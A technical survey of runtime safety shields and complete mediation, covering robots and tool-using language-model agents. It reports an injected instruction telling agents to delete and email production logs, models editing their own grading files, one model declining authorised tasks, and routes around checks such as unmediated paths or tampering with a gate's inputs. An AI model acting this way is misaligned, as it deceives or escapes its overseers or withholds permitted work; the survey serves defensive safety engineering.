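It is often impossible to tell whether a single command to a physical system is correct, so the Simplex architecture checks the state that the command would lead to. It allows the command if a simple, trusted controller could still stabilise the system from that state. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) used this approach to replace control software while the system was running, with a semiconductor-making machine as their example.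 Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to controllers that learn by trial and error. They compute the shield in advance by treating safety as a game against the environment. An action is allowed only if it leads to a state from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does next. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or correct an unsafe choice before it is carried out. Computing the shield requires a simplified model of the environment that includes everything the real one can do.

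A predictive safety filter does the calculation while the system is running. The filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) searches for a backup trajectory that starts with the proposed action and ends in a known safe set. If there is none, it makes the smallest change to the action that allows one. If no change works, the system continues along the last backup trajectory the filter found.

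### The working rule

All these designs follow one rule: admit an action only if the backup controller can still keep the system safe afterwards.

On a dry floor, the backup controller brakes the cart to a stop at 2.5 m/s². From 2 m/s, the cart stops in 0.8 metres, or 0.9 metres with the 0.1-metre clearance. Suppose the learned controller proposes not to brake for the next tenth of a second. The cart would roll 0.2 metres and then need another 0.9 metres, so the shield allows the command only if the wall is at least 1.1 metres away. A shield that checked only the next position would allow the command at 0.3 metres, too late for the cart to stop before the wall.

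At 1.05 metres, the shield rejects the command. A Simplex design hands control to the backup controller, which brakes fully. A predictive filter calculates that braking at 0.6 m/s² for this step is enough. In both designs, the learned controller can regain control as soon as one of its commands passes the check.

The shield in the supplier's third claim uses a weaker rule. It predicts where a command leads within two seconds but does not check whether full braking would still work afterwards. This makes no difference to a cart at 2 m/s, which can stop in 0.8 seconds. A vehicle with the same brakes at 12 m/s needs 28.8 metres to stop, but it could pass the check without braking when it is 24.3 metres from a wall.

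*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof that the rule works. Its checking component stores a complete backup plan that keeps the system safe forever, such as "brake fully until the cart stops, then hold the brake". It replaces this plan only with another that it has proved permanently safe. If it starts with such a plan, it always has one, so the system stays safe.

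The proof does not depend on how the plans are made, so even the backup controller can be an unverified neural network. If a check takes too long, the system follows the stored plan. In one simulation, neural networks steering a group of F-16s caused a collision when run without the checks. With the checks, 15 aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart.

Mehmood and colleagues assume an accurate model of the system. If the floor may be wet, the shield has to be designed for a backup controller that brakes at only 1.8 m/s². It then allows the no-braking command only at distances of 1.41 metres or more, so on a dry floor it intervenes 31 centimetres earlier than necessary.

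### Recovery-based shielding with a learned model

If the model is learned from data, the shield can only establish that the backup controller will probably succeed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends this to a guarantee for a whole run. The method fits a Gaussian process to each state variable and updates these models as the system runs. A Gaussian process predicts both a value and its uncertainty, which grows where data is sparse.

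The designers must provide a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region inside the safe set that the system never leaves under that controller. At each step the shield does the following:

1. It predicts the result of the proposed action, followed by *N* steps under the backup controller.
2. It surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability.
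3. It admits the action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

Let εₜ be the permitted probability that recovery fails after the action at step *t*. If the run starts in the invariant set, the theorem states that

P(every state up to step *T* is safe) ≥ 1 − (ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_T).

The proof is by induction. If an action passes the check, the backup controller can recover with a probability of at least 1 − εₜ. If the action fails, the backup controller continues a recovery that an earlier check covered. Adding up the failure probabilities across the steps gives the bound. With εₜ at one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 98 per cent for 200 steps and 90 per cent for 1,000.

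To apply this theorem to the ellipsoids, Goodall needs three premises:

- The true dynamics and the backup controller have finite Lipschitz constants.
- The model is well calibrated, meaning that its errors stay within a fixed multiple of its stated uncertainty, with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
- The predicted states stay close enough to a normal distribution for the method to ignore any skewness or heavy tails.

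Goodall tested the third premise with 5,000 sampled trajectories per task. The pole-balancing samples mostly passed the test for normality. In the first obstacle-avoidance task, 13 of 21 time steps failed it, including all of the last nine. The deviations were small, and a sample this large can reveal small deviations, but a 99.99 per cent guarantee depends on the extreme tails of the distribution. Goodall also sized the ellipsoids with the formula for a single normal variable. With four state variables, such an ellipsoid contains only about 99.2 per cent of the distribution, although a state outside it may still be safe.

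In the experiments, the shielded controllers had no violations at the end of training in any of ten simulated tasks. The table compares some of these controllers with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which train a controller to limit its expected violations. Each cell gives the average task score and the share of safe runs.

| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 200, 100% | 200, 100% | 188, 91% |
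| Balance a pole while moving at a set speed | 31, 100% | 152, 98% | 171, 81% |
| Drive an underpowered car up a hill | 91, 100% | −30, 99.5% | 73, 88% |
| Reach a target behind an obstacle | 23, 100% | 15, 94% | 34, 0% |
| One-legged hopping robot | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 98% | 624, 0% |

Violations occurred early in training, before the model was well calibrated. The comparison also favours the shield, because the other two methods have no backup controller or invariant set to start from.

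The hopping robot results show how much the shield's performance depends on that backup controller. The shield intervened at all 1,000 steps, so the learned controller never acted. The robot earned the full reward for staying upright but made no progress. Goodall attributes this to the difficulty of verifying a large enough invariant set for such a complex system.

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train the backup controller too, by minimising its probability of reaching an unsafe state. For systems with finitely many states, they prove that the shield is safe if the learned transition probabilities are accurate enough. The guarantee requires visiting each state-action pair a number of times proportional to (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where *H* is the look-ahead and ε′ the tolerance. With 50 states, a look-ahead of 20 steps and a tolerance of 0.001, that is 20 billion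 visits per pair, not counting a constant and a logarithmic factor.

### A shield for agents that use software tools

The same approach can protect software. An agent built on a large language model acts through tool calls, such as reading a file or sending an email, and some of these cannot be undone. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) treats the language model as an unknown controller and the surrounding software as the system it controls. Its shield bounds the probability of irreversible harm within a task of at most *T* calls.

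The full state would be the whole transcript of the task, which has no fixed size, so engineers replace it with an abstract state, a short list of yes-or-no facts such as "the agent has permission to write" or "a destructive call has been made". They also sort the tool calls into a finite number of types, including HALT, which hands control to a human. The shield is a table that lists the calls permitted in each abstract state, and HALT is always permitted.

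The certificate rests on four assumptions:

- **A1, Markov property.** Given the abstract state and the call, the rest of the transcript does not affect the probabilities of the next abstract state.
- **A2, irreversibility.** Once the system is in an unsafe state, it stays there.
- **A3, safe stop.** From every state that is not already unsafe, HALT leads to a safe end.
- **A4, independence from the controller.** The same call in the same abstract state has the same outcome probabilities, whichever model issued it.

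A1 and A4 require the facts and call types to record everything relevant to safety. If "delete" is a single call type, but deleting a temporary file is harmless and deleting a database is not, the outcome depends on something missing from the table.

### From logs to a bound

The learned dynamics model here is a set of transition probabilities, estimated by counting what followed each call in the logs. Baheri and Wei give each estimate a confidence set, a range of probabilities consistent with the data.

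Ordinary statistical bounds assume a fixed sample size, but an agent may stop using a tool after a bad result, so the number of observations can depend on the outcomes. Baheri and Wei therefore choose a number *n* for each pair of state and call before looking at the logs, and use exactly the first *n* outcomes. If the logs contain fewer than *n* outcomes for a pair, the confidence set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes. Engineers must list those possible outcomes in advance but need not specify their probabilities.

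Otherwise the set contains all distributions whose total absolute difference from the estimate is at most

β = √((2/n) · ln((2^k − 2)·R/δ)),

where *k* is the number of possible outcomes, *R* the number of pairs, and δ the probability that any of the sets misses the truth. Suppose a call either causes harm or leaves the state unchanged, and harm followed in ten of 1,000 logged cases. With *R* at 100 and δ at 0.05, β is 0.129. Half of this can move from the safe outcome to the harmful one, so the worst probability of harm in the set is 7.4 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

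Robust value iteration combines these worst cases over the whole task. Let V_k(s) be the bound on the probability of harm within *k* calls from state *s*. It is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after HALT. For every other state, V₀ is 0, and

V_k(s) = max over permitted calls *a*, max over *q* in the confidence set for (s, a), of Σ q(s′)·V_{k−1}(s′).

The program takes the most dangerous permitted call with the most dangerous probabilities and repeats this *T* times. If the call in the example is always permitted, the bound for ten calls is 54 per cent, although a true rate of 1 per cent per call would give 9.6 per cent. With 100,000 observations and the same rate of harm, the bound falls to 15 per cent.

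The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, V_T bounds the risk for every controller that uses only permitted calls. A controller may use the whole transcript, choose at random or try to cause harm, but it must pick a permitted call at each step, and under A1 no permitted call can be worse than the maximum in the formula. A company can therefore replace the language model without recalculating the certificate, as long as the environment, tools and permissions stay the same. The theorem covers only calls that pass through the shield.

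To build the shield, the program starts with every call permitted and removes them one at a time until the bound meets the risk budget. It favours removals that reduce risk a lot while hindering the task little, and it tries to keep the goal reachable. The same logs can be used to choose the shield and to certify it, because the confidence sets do not depend on which calls the shield permits.

### The grid and the file system

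The first test used a 7 × 7 grid with an unsafe block of nine cells in the middle. The agent had 16 moves to get from one corner to the opposite one, and each move had a 16 per cent chance of slipping. Because Baheri and Wei knew the true probabilities, they could calculate each shield's exact worst-case risk. They set the risk budget at 10 per cent and drew 100 independent datasets at each of two sizes.

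| Logged episodes per dataset | Datasets where the certificate and budget held | Average certified risk | Average true worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100 of 100 | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| 12,000 | 100 of 100 | 7.4% | 0.8% |

The certified risk bounds held every time but were about 9 to 38 times larger than the true risk. The true risk rose with more data because smaller confidence sets let the program permit more moves.

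The second test was a simulated file system in which the agent had to obtain confirmation and then write to a protected production directory. The agent could cause harm by changing the directory's permissions before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs contained 4,000 episodes of a competent agent and no example of either hazard. Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs and averaged the results over 200 repetitions.

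| Shield | Certified risk | Harm by an adversarial controller | Share of state–call pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust (their own) | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Bayesian, with 95 per cent bounds | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Forbids calls seen fewer than ten times in a state | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Treats the estimated probabilities as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0%, for that agent | 100% | 0% |

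A competent agent succeeded in 99 per cent of runs behind each of these shields. The fourth shield failed because it gave hazards absent from the logs a probability of zero. When a call had never been seen in a given state, the robust shield treated its outcome as completely uncertain and blocked the call if it could lead to harm. It could do this only because the engineers had listed harm as a possible outcome. If they leave a possible outcome off the list, the guarantee no longer holds.

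### Seven controllers behind one shield

Baheri and Wei then placed seven controllers behind a single shield built from the scripted agent's logs. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each run with and without randomness in its answers. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of these, the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. When the shield blocked a call, the model could try again, but four blocked calls in a row ended the episode.

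| Controller | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, no randomness | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion, no randomness | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion, no randomness | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7 billion, with randomness | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

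No episode run with the shield was unsafe. This implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that each controller's failure rate with the shield is below 2 per cent and that the average rate across controllers is below 0.29 per cent.

Without randomness, the largest model was unsafe only when attacked, and the attack succeeded in 31 of 39 cases. The shield stopped all 31 by blocking only the injected deletions. The middle model tended to change permissions before getting confirmation. When the shield blocked that call, the model often got the confirmation and completed the task.

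The models are small and date from 2024. A more capable agent might find ways to cause harm that are not recorded in the abstract states, and the theorem would not cover those.

### Testing the Markov assumption

A1 is the hardest assumption to justify. Baheri and Wei test it by checking whether the outcome of a call depends on the previous abstract state as well as the current one. They found no dependence in any of the 160 testable state–call pairs on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they removed "has confirmation" from the abstract state, they found a dependence in four of seven pairs.

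The test can refute the assumption but not confirm it, because it covers only pairs that occur often in the logs and looks back only one step. Suppose an agent copies a password into an ordinary-looking file and emails that file five calls later. Whether the email causes harm depends on the copying, which the abstract state may not record. If the logged agent never did this, the logs contain no data that could reveal the problem. Looking further back requires more data. When Baheri and Wei added the previous call to the test, no pair on the grid had enough observations.

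They also calculate how much a small violation raises the bound. If the history can change the outcome probabilities by a total of at most η, the bound rises by at most Tη/2. For T = 10 calls and η = 0.02, the increase is up to ten percentage points, as large as the whole risk budget in the grid test. Engineers cannot get a guaranteed value of η from the logs, so they have to assume one.

### What blocking costs

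Baheri and Wei prove that a shield that permits only HALT has a certified risk of zero, and they call it "safe and useless". Mehmood and colleagues make the same point about a checking component that rejects every new plan. They therefore prove a second theorem, on transparency, which states that the shield never interferes if the learned controller's commands always leave a safe plan available and the backup planner and the check always find such a plan when one exists. Real planners and checks often miss safe plans, so real shields also block some safe actions.

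The losses vary widely between tasks. In one test, the robust shield on the grid forbade 50.5 per cent of the relevant moves. It would have forbidden only 25.5 per cent if the method could have used all the logged data instead of the first *n* outcomes for each pair. The smallest language model always began with a forbidden call and completed no tasks with or without the shield. In Goodall's task of balancing a pole at a set speed, the shielded controller scored 31, while CPO scored 152 with violations in 2 per cent of runs. Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on the harm a violation would cause.

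*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that allow a small risk instead of none. It proves that any such shield that guarantees the risk limit must interfere with at least one safe controller.

A version of their proof with the cart shows why. Suppose the cart goes at random to one of two aisles, each with a shortcut that causes a collision 2 per cent of the time, and the designers accept a total risk of 1 per cent. A controller that takes the shortcut in only one of the aisles meets the limit, whichever aisle it is. A shield that never interferes with such controllers must permit the shortcut in both aisles, so it also permits a controller that always takes the shortcut, with a total risk of 2 per cent. The shield observes only one aisle during a run, so it cannot determine what the controller would have done in the other.

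The designers can decide in advance which shortcut to permit, but the shield then blocks some controllers that would have been safe. Another common method blocks an action only if it is much riskier than the safest alternative. Heck and colleagues show that this gives no guarantee, because several small risks can add up to more than the limit. Their own shields keep the guarantee and permit more actions as they process more recorded histories, but may need a very large number of histories.

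HALT may itself cause problems. A cart can stop almost anywhere, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest a backup plan in which the aircraft fly in separate circles until a human intervenes. Similarly, a software agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave the records inconsistent. Assumption A3 then fails, and the engineers need a backup controller that can finish the move or undo it.

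## Complete mediation: whether every action passes the check

A shield's guarantee covers only the actions that pass through the shield. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" to mean that every action that could cause the harm passes through the check. They developed the idea in the 1970s for shared computers, and recent work on AI agents builds directly on it.

### The reference monitor

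Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force on computers whose users had different security clearances. Any of these users might write a hostile program. Anderson therefore recommended a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what it may do. The monitor has to meet three requirements:

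1. Every attempt goes through it.
2. Nobody can tamper with it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If some programs skip the check, Anderson counts them as part of the security mechanism, so they must also resist tampering and be small enough to analyse. A Honeywell computer of the time failed this test. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system, which the program had to call for input and output, ran without that confinement. The operating system therefore counted as part of the security mechanism, and with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

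A shield that predicts with a large world model has the same size problem, but its designers can still keep the component that passes commands to the motor small.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists complete mediation as one of eight design principles. The principle applies to start-up, recovery from faults, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request. If a system stores the result of a check to save time, it has to update that result when someone's permissions change.

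### Why the shield's records cannot settle the question

The argument for complete mediation has five steps:

1. A shield's theorem covers the commands that the shield admits. For the cart, it guarantees that full braking will still work after any such command.
2. Whether the cart hits the wall depends on what its motor and brakes do, wherever their commands come from.
3. If a command can reach them by another path, the theorem places no limit on what that command does.
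4. The theorem can therefore be true of a cart that crashes.
5. The shield's records contain only what passed through it, so they cannot show whether another path exists.

Suppose the cart has a maintenance panel that connects directly to the motor controller, so that technicians can move the cart around the workshop. The cart is travelling at 2 m/s, 0.9 metres from a wall, when the shield orders full braking and the panel releases the brakes for a tenth of a second. The cart rolls 0.2 metres, leaving 0.7 metres for a stop that takes 0.8. It hits the wall at 0.7 m/s, even though the shield's output was correct at every step.

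If this cart and an identical one without a panel do the same work for a month, and nobody touches the panel, their shields record the same commands and decisions. These records cannot show which cart has the second path, however many decisions they contain. Zhan, Ma and Haddadi (2026) state the general point for AI agents in *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents*: if harm can occur through an unobserved path, records of the normal path cannot distinguish a safe run from an undetected bypass.

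Adding the cart's position to the records helps only partly, because a brief release of the brakes looks much like a wet patch. A separate sensor on the brakes could tell the two apart, but only after a bypass. A crash-rate bound based on counted collisions includes those that the panel causes, but it holds only if people use the panel as often in future as they did during the test.

Evidence that there is no path around the check has to come from examining the system itself. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend line-by-line inspection of software and physical examination of hardware, because normal use rarely exercises an improper path. Anderson similarly argues that if a team hired to break into a system fails, the system's security is still unknown.

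### Formal statements of the premise

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) states complete mediation as explicit assumptions of a theorem. In this design, a software agent attaches a machine-checkable proof to every tool call. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is correct. For example, a travel agency's agent may have to prove that each booking keeps a family's total spending within €2,000. Under these assumptions, the theorem guarantees that such limits hold at every moment, even if the agent is hostile.

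Three of its assumptions bear directly on mediation. Coverage requires the model of each tool to include every state that can occur during a call, including states caused by other people or programs. Fidelity requires the Airlock's records of the world to remain accurate. Isolation requires the agent to affect the world only through calls that the Airlock carries out.

Suppose isolation fails because the agent has the family's card details. The Airlock's ledger shows €1,900 of spending when the agent makes a €300 payment directly, bringing the family's total to €2,200. At least one other premise of the theorem must then fail too, and which one fails depends on the ledger.

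| What happens to the ledger | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| It stays at €1,900 | Fidelity fails, because the ledger no longer describes the spending |
| It rises to €2,200, but the tool models leave out direct payments | Coverage fails |
| It rises to €2,200, and the models include direct payments | Every call might coincide with a breach, so no call has a valid proof, and the Airlock's own background routine cannot be proved safe either |
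| It stays at €1,900, and the contract counts this as a true description | A ledger within the limit no longer implies spending within the limit |

With isolation, anything that can happen during a call could also happen if none of the agent's processes were running. Engineers can therefore verify each tool once and use the result for every agent. Baheri and Wei's certificate needs a similar condition because it assumes that a call's outcome does not depend on the model that issued it. An agent that could also change files directly might alter that outcome.

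Ciliberto and colleagues note that isolation is sufficient but not necessary. An agent may keep direct access to a service if the models cover everything it could do there and the limits still hold. Isolation also doesn't stop other people from spending the money. To prevent that, the Airlock has to keep the payment credentials, and the payment provider has to reject instructions from anyone else.

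An agent that keeps learning after deployment raises the further question of whether it could learn to change the check. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, rule this out by assumption. The learned parts may influence which actions the agent proposes, but they cannot write to the gate's code, its list of permitted effects or the store of operator signatures. The probability that the agent ever exceeds its authority is then at most

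δ_A + δ_impl + δ_hash,

where δ_A is the probability that the gate misjudges an action's effects, δ_impl that something bypasses the gate, and δ_hash that someone substitutes a different set of permissions without detection. What the agent learns does not appear in the bound, so even a badly mistaken lesson cannot widen its authority. But the theorem supplies no value for δ_impl. If a second path exists and the agent is certain to use it, δ_impl is 1 and the bound is useless.

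### What the experiments tested

Ciliberto and colleagues checked their definitions and theorems with the proof assistant Lean 4 but left practical evaluation to later work.

Zhan and colleagues ran experiments on skills, which are files of instructions that an AI agent loads for particular tasks. A skill for a living-room camera may explain how to start the stream and also require the consent of everyone who lives there. Developers tend to delete instructions that a more capable model no longer needs. If everyone has consented in all the test cases, deleting the consent rule changes no test result.

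The researchers built 12 skills for a simulated home, covering actions such as unlocking a door or streaming from a microphone. For each of four models, an automatic procedure deleted every instruction the model did not need to complete authorised tasks. This removed 94.5 to 97.9 per cent of the clauses. The researchers then repeated the authorised requests with one required condition missing, such as consent, and counted how often the forbidden effect occurred. They also tested restoring the rules, either in the model's prompt or in a check just before the tool runs.

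| Model | Full skill | Shortened skill | Rules in the prompt | Check before the tool | Authorised tasks completed, full skill | Authorised tasks completed, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 34 of 36 | 27 of 36 |
| Grok-4.6 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 34 of 36 | 33 of 36 |
| Gemma4:31b | 36 | 108 | 28 | 0 | 33 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Qwen3.8:27b | 2 | 56 | 1 | 0 | 35 of 36 | 32 of 36 |

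The middle columns give the number of forbidden effects in 108 attempts. Every protected action had to pass through a single check. The check was fail-closed, meaning it refused any request with missing, outdated or mismatched details. A separate program observed the effects directly rather than relying on the tool's report.

The check blocked none of the authorised requests in these runs. GPT-5.6-sol failed to complete nine authorised tasks because it declined to propose them, and this loss exceeded the permitted ten percentage points. Adding an explanation of responsibilities to the prompt brought all four models within the limit, although one more refusal would have put GPT-5.6-sol over it.

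A stricter version of the check, which requires an exact match with the permission, can easily block legitimate work. It rejected eight authorised proposals to export a record of who had been at home because the models had filled in an optional field that the permission did not include.

Zhan and colleagues also connected two of the models to a real camera. Unauthorized requests reached the camera with the shortened skill alone, but none did with the check in place. These results are evidence that the check decides correctly, but the experiments assumed complete mediation and did not test it. Zhan and colleagues state that their zero counts do not limit how many bypasses could have gone unobserved.

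Qin and colleagues tested their gate on software-repair tasks with two small language models. Without the gate, the models edited the files used to grade them in 27 and 31 per cent of runs, and in all 12 runs of each model's hardest task. With the gate, no such edit went through. This too is evidence only about actions that reached the gate, and the researchers exclude physical execution from their claims.

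### Mediation for a physical system

Anderson's concept assumes physical security, protected communications and working hardware, but providing these is much of the problem for a cart. The shield must have actuator authority, meaning the motor and brakes respond only to commands it has approved. A check inside the navigation computer does not ensure this if the motor controller also accepts commands from elsewhere.

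An emergency-stop button can bypass the check if braking is safe in every state the cart can reach. It would need to go through the check on a vehicle whose load could topple under sudden braking. Mediation covers only commands, so if a forklift could push the cart, the designers have to include that push in their model of the cart's motion.

The shield itself may freeze or lose its connection. For such pauses, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest a lease, a permission that expires unless the Airlock keeps renewing it. The cart's motor controller could likewise brake whenever a tenth of a second passes without a renewal.

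The shield also has to act while braking can still prevent the collision. Let *v* be the speed, *a* the deceleration under full braking and *c* the clearance. If the speed stays constant until the brakes take effect, the shield may admit another step without braking only when

distance ≥ c + v·(t_old + t_step + t_brake) + v²/(2a).

Here t_old is the age of the measurement, t_step the time until the next decision and t_brake the delay before the brakes respond. A shield that ignores t_old and t_brake can brake too late even if it checks every command. The earlier limit of 1.1 metres at 2 m/s allowed only for a step of 0.1 seconds. If the measurement is also 0.05 seconds old and the brakes take 0.15 seconds to respond, the limit rises to 1.5 metres.

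Writing and checking a proof takes time, so a software agent's reading of the state can also be out of date by the time it acts. In the design of Ciliberto and colleagues, the agent may use an older reading, but its proof must then hold in every state that could have arisen since. The agent specifies how old the reading may be in the Airlock's control steps, not seconds, so engineers have to limit separately how long each step takes.

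A recent reading can still be false. If the learned controller can alter the position estimate that the shield uses, it can influence the shield's decision without changing the code. The rule against writing to the gate should therefore also cover the gate's inputs.

Doing nothing can also cause harm. The robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate had to lift it before the wax overheated. A shield that only responds to proposed actions would do nothing if the controller proposed none. Ciliberto and colleagues address this with a control step that the Airlock runs whether or not the agent has made a request. The step waits if the limits are certain to hold for another period. Otherwise it corrects the situation or ends the task, and engineers must prove in advance that its response will keep the system within the limits. For the hotplate, this means lifting the pan early enough even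 if the controller has stopped responding.

### Hard cases

Actions that are each permitted can be harmful in combination. For example, either of two carts could park beside a fire exit and leave enough room to pass, but together they would block it. Qin and colleagues use the example of an agent that is permitted to read a secret and to send data over the network. A gate that checks only these two permissions would allow a program that does both. They therefore treat the flow of secret data to the network as a separate effect with its own permission.

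They prove that an agent can then combine any number of new skills without exceeding its authority, provided the gate accounts for every such interaction and checks each combined program. If the steps arrive as separate requests, the gate also needs a record of the earlier ones. For the carts, the shield has to check both positions together.

Effects that occur through people are harder to control. An agent's message to a technician may pass the check, but the check does not cover what the technician does next. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar difficulty with a tax adviser who receives someone's income details and could pass them to a company that compiles mailing lists. In 1975, computer systems that kept some control over information after its release were rare and incomplete. If the model included everything a recipient might do, the check would reject almost any message.

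The check often works better on the dangerous equipment than on the agent. If the technician's commands to the motor also go through the shield, a misleading message from the agent cannot cause a collision that the shield would have prevented. This does not work for private information, because nobody can check every later conversation, so the designers can only restrict in advance what the agent may disclose and to whom.

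Complete mediation can also end after certification, when an update adds a remote-control feature to the cart or a payment provider starts accepting instructions from another source. Qin and colleagues give each agent a digest, a short code that anyone can recompute from the agent's permissions and compare. The digest deliberately leaves out tool versions, so it can stay the same when an updated tool has new effects. Ciliberto and colleagues propose recording which conditions each proof depends on, so that engineers can find the certificates affected by a change once someone has noticed it.

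Saltzer and Schroeder recommend refusing access by default. Under this rule, a new command channel on the cart stays disconnected until engineers put it behind the shield. A mistake usually blocks something legitimate, and people soon complain. If the motor controller instead accepts every channel not explicitly forbidden, a channel that engineers forget stays open and may go unnoticed until someone uses it.

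## Whether the check itself is correct

Even if every command passes through the shield, the cart can crash because the check is wrong. The check is correct only if four conditions hold, and any one of them can fail on its own.

| Question | A failure on the cart |
|---|---|
| Does the written safe set capture the harm? | The designers measure the distance to the wall from the bumper, but the load sticks out 15 centimetres further. A cart that stops with ten centimetres of clearance has already driven its load into the wall. |
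| Is the mathematics right? | The designers write the stopping distance as v²/10 instead of v²/5. At 2 m/s the shield reserves 0.4 metres, but the cart needs 0.8. |
| Does the program implement the mathematics? | The program drops the decimals of the speed, so 1.9 m/s becomes 1 m/s. It calculates a stopping distance of 0.2 metres instead of 0.72. |
| Is the deployed system the one the engineers checked? | An update installs a retrained network, and nobody repeats the proof. |

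A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, can settle the second question and help with the third. It cannot settle the first, because the proof assumes the written definition of the safe set. Engineers can only test that definition on cases whose answer they already know. For example, the definition is incomplete if it classifies a recorded accident as safe.

### Rounding and the order of addition

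Many verifiers treat a network as a calculation with real numbers, but the computer on the cart rounds its results. In the common double-precision format, a number has 53 significant binary digits. The format cannot store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³, so the order of three terms can change their sum:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

With real numbers, both sums are 1. A neuron may add hundreds of products, and the order in which it adds them can depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once.

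Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce. Rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculation, but does not ensure practical soundness. For example, suppose a network adds three terms whose exact sum is 1, and the deployed program adds them in an order that makes rounding produce 0. A verifier that adds them in another order, where no step needs rounding, computes the interval [1, 1], which excludes the program's output.

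One study tested eight verifiers, including two methods that alpha-beta-CROWN builds on, using networks designed to behave differently in different computing environments. One network classified 98 per cent of test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.1 per cent at another. None of the verifiers was sound in practice, because each missed behaviour that a change of precision could trigger. This matters most when engineers cannot trust whoever supplied the network.

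Szász and colleagues also prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it follows the exact order, precision and rounding of a program that always runs the same way. The cart's designers would have to choose the processor and the software library before the proof and not change them afterwards.

Another option is to verify the code that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose program verifiers on this task, allowing 15 minutes per problem. Most of the verdicts were inconclusive, and 3 per cent were wrong.

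### Adding an allowance for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, instead bounds the total effect of rounding on the output. The method applies to classifiers. Suppose a camera network on the cart gives each floor image *x* a score for "dry" and a score for "wet". The margin m(x) is the winning score minus the other, and *L* is a Lipschitz constant for the margin. In exact real arithmetic, if m(x) > L·ε, every image within distance ε of *x* gets the same answer as *x*.

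Rounding breaks this rule because it can move the output by a fixed amount however close two images are. Murray's check therefore subtracts two allowances:

m̂(x) − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here m̂ is the margin that the computer calculates, E₁ limits its rounding error at *x*, and E₂ limits the rounding error at every image within ε of *x*. For any such image x′, the real-number margin is at least the one at *x* minus L·ε, which is at least m̂(x) − E₁ − L·ε. The calculated margin at x′ is therefore at least m̂(x) − E₁ − L·ε − E₂. If m̂(x) is 0.50, *L* is 1.2 and ε is 0.3, then 0.14 is left for E₁ and E₂ together. The image passes if each is 0.02 and fails if each is 0.08.

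The certifier computes the allowances layer by layer. If the values entering a layer are off by at most *D*, those leaving it are off by at most αD + β, where α is the most the layer can amplify an error and β is the new rounding error. The value of β grows with the number of products in each sum and with the size of the values. The bound holds for any order of addition, although the computer-checked proof fixes one order. The theorem has four main conditions:

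- No result exceeds the largest number that the format can store. The certifier checks this at every layer.
- The activation functions add no rounding of their own. ReLU meets this condition, but smooth functions such as the sigmoid do not.
- Every operation rounds in the standard way, which some specialised hardware does not do.
- *L* is a valid limit for every image within ε.

Murray tested the method on six classifiers that use 32-bit numbers. The last column of the table shows a version that first runs the network with 64-bit numbers to measure the rounding error at the input and set smaller allowances.

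| Test data | Certified, real numbers assumed | Certified, with allowances | Certified, with measured allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
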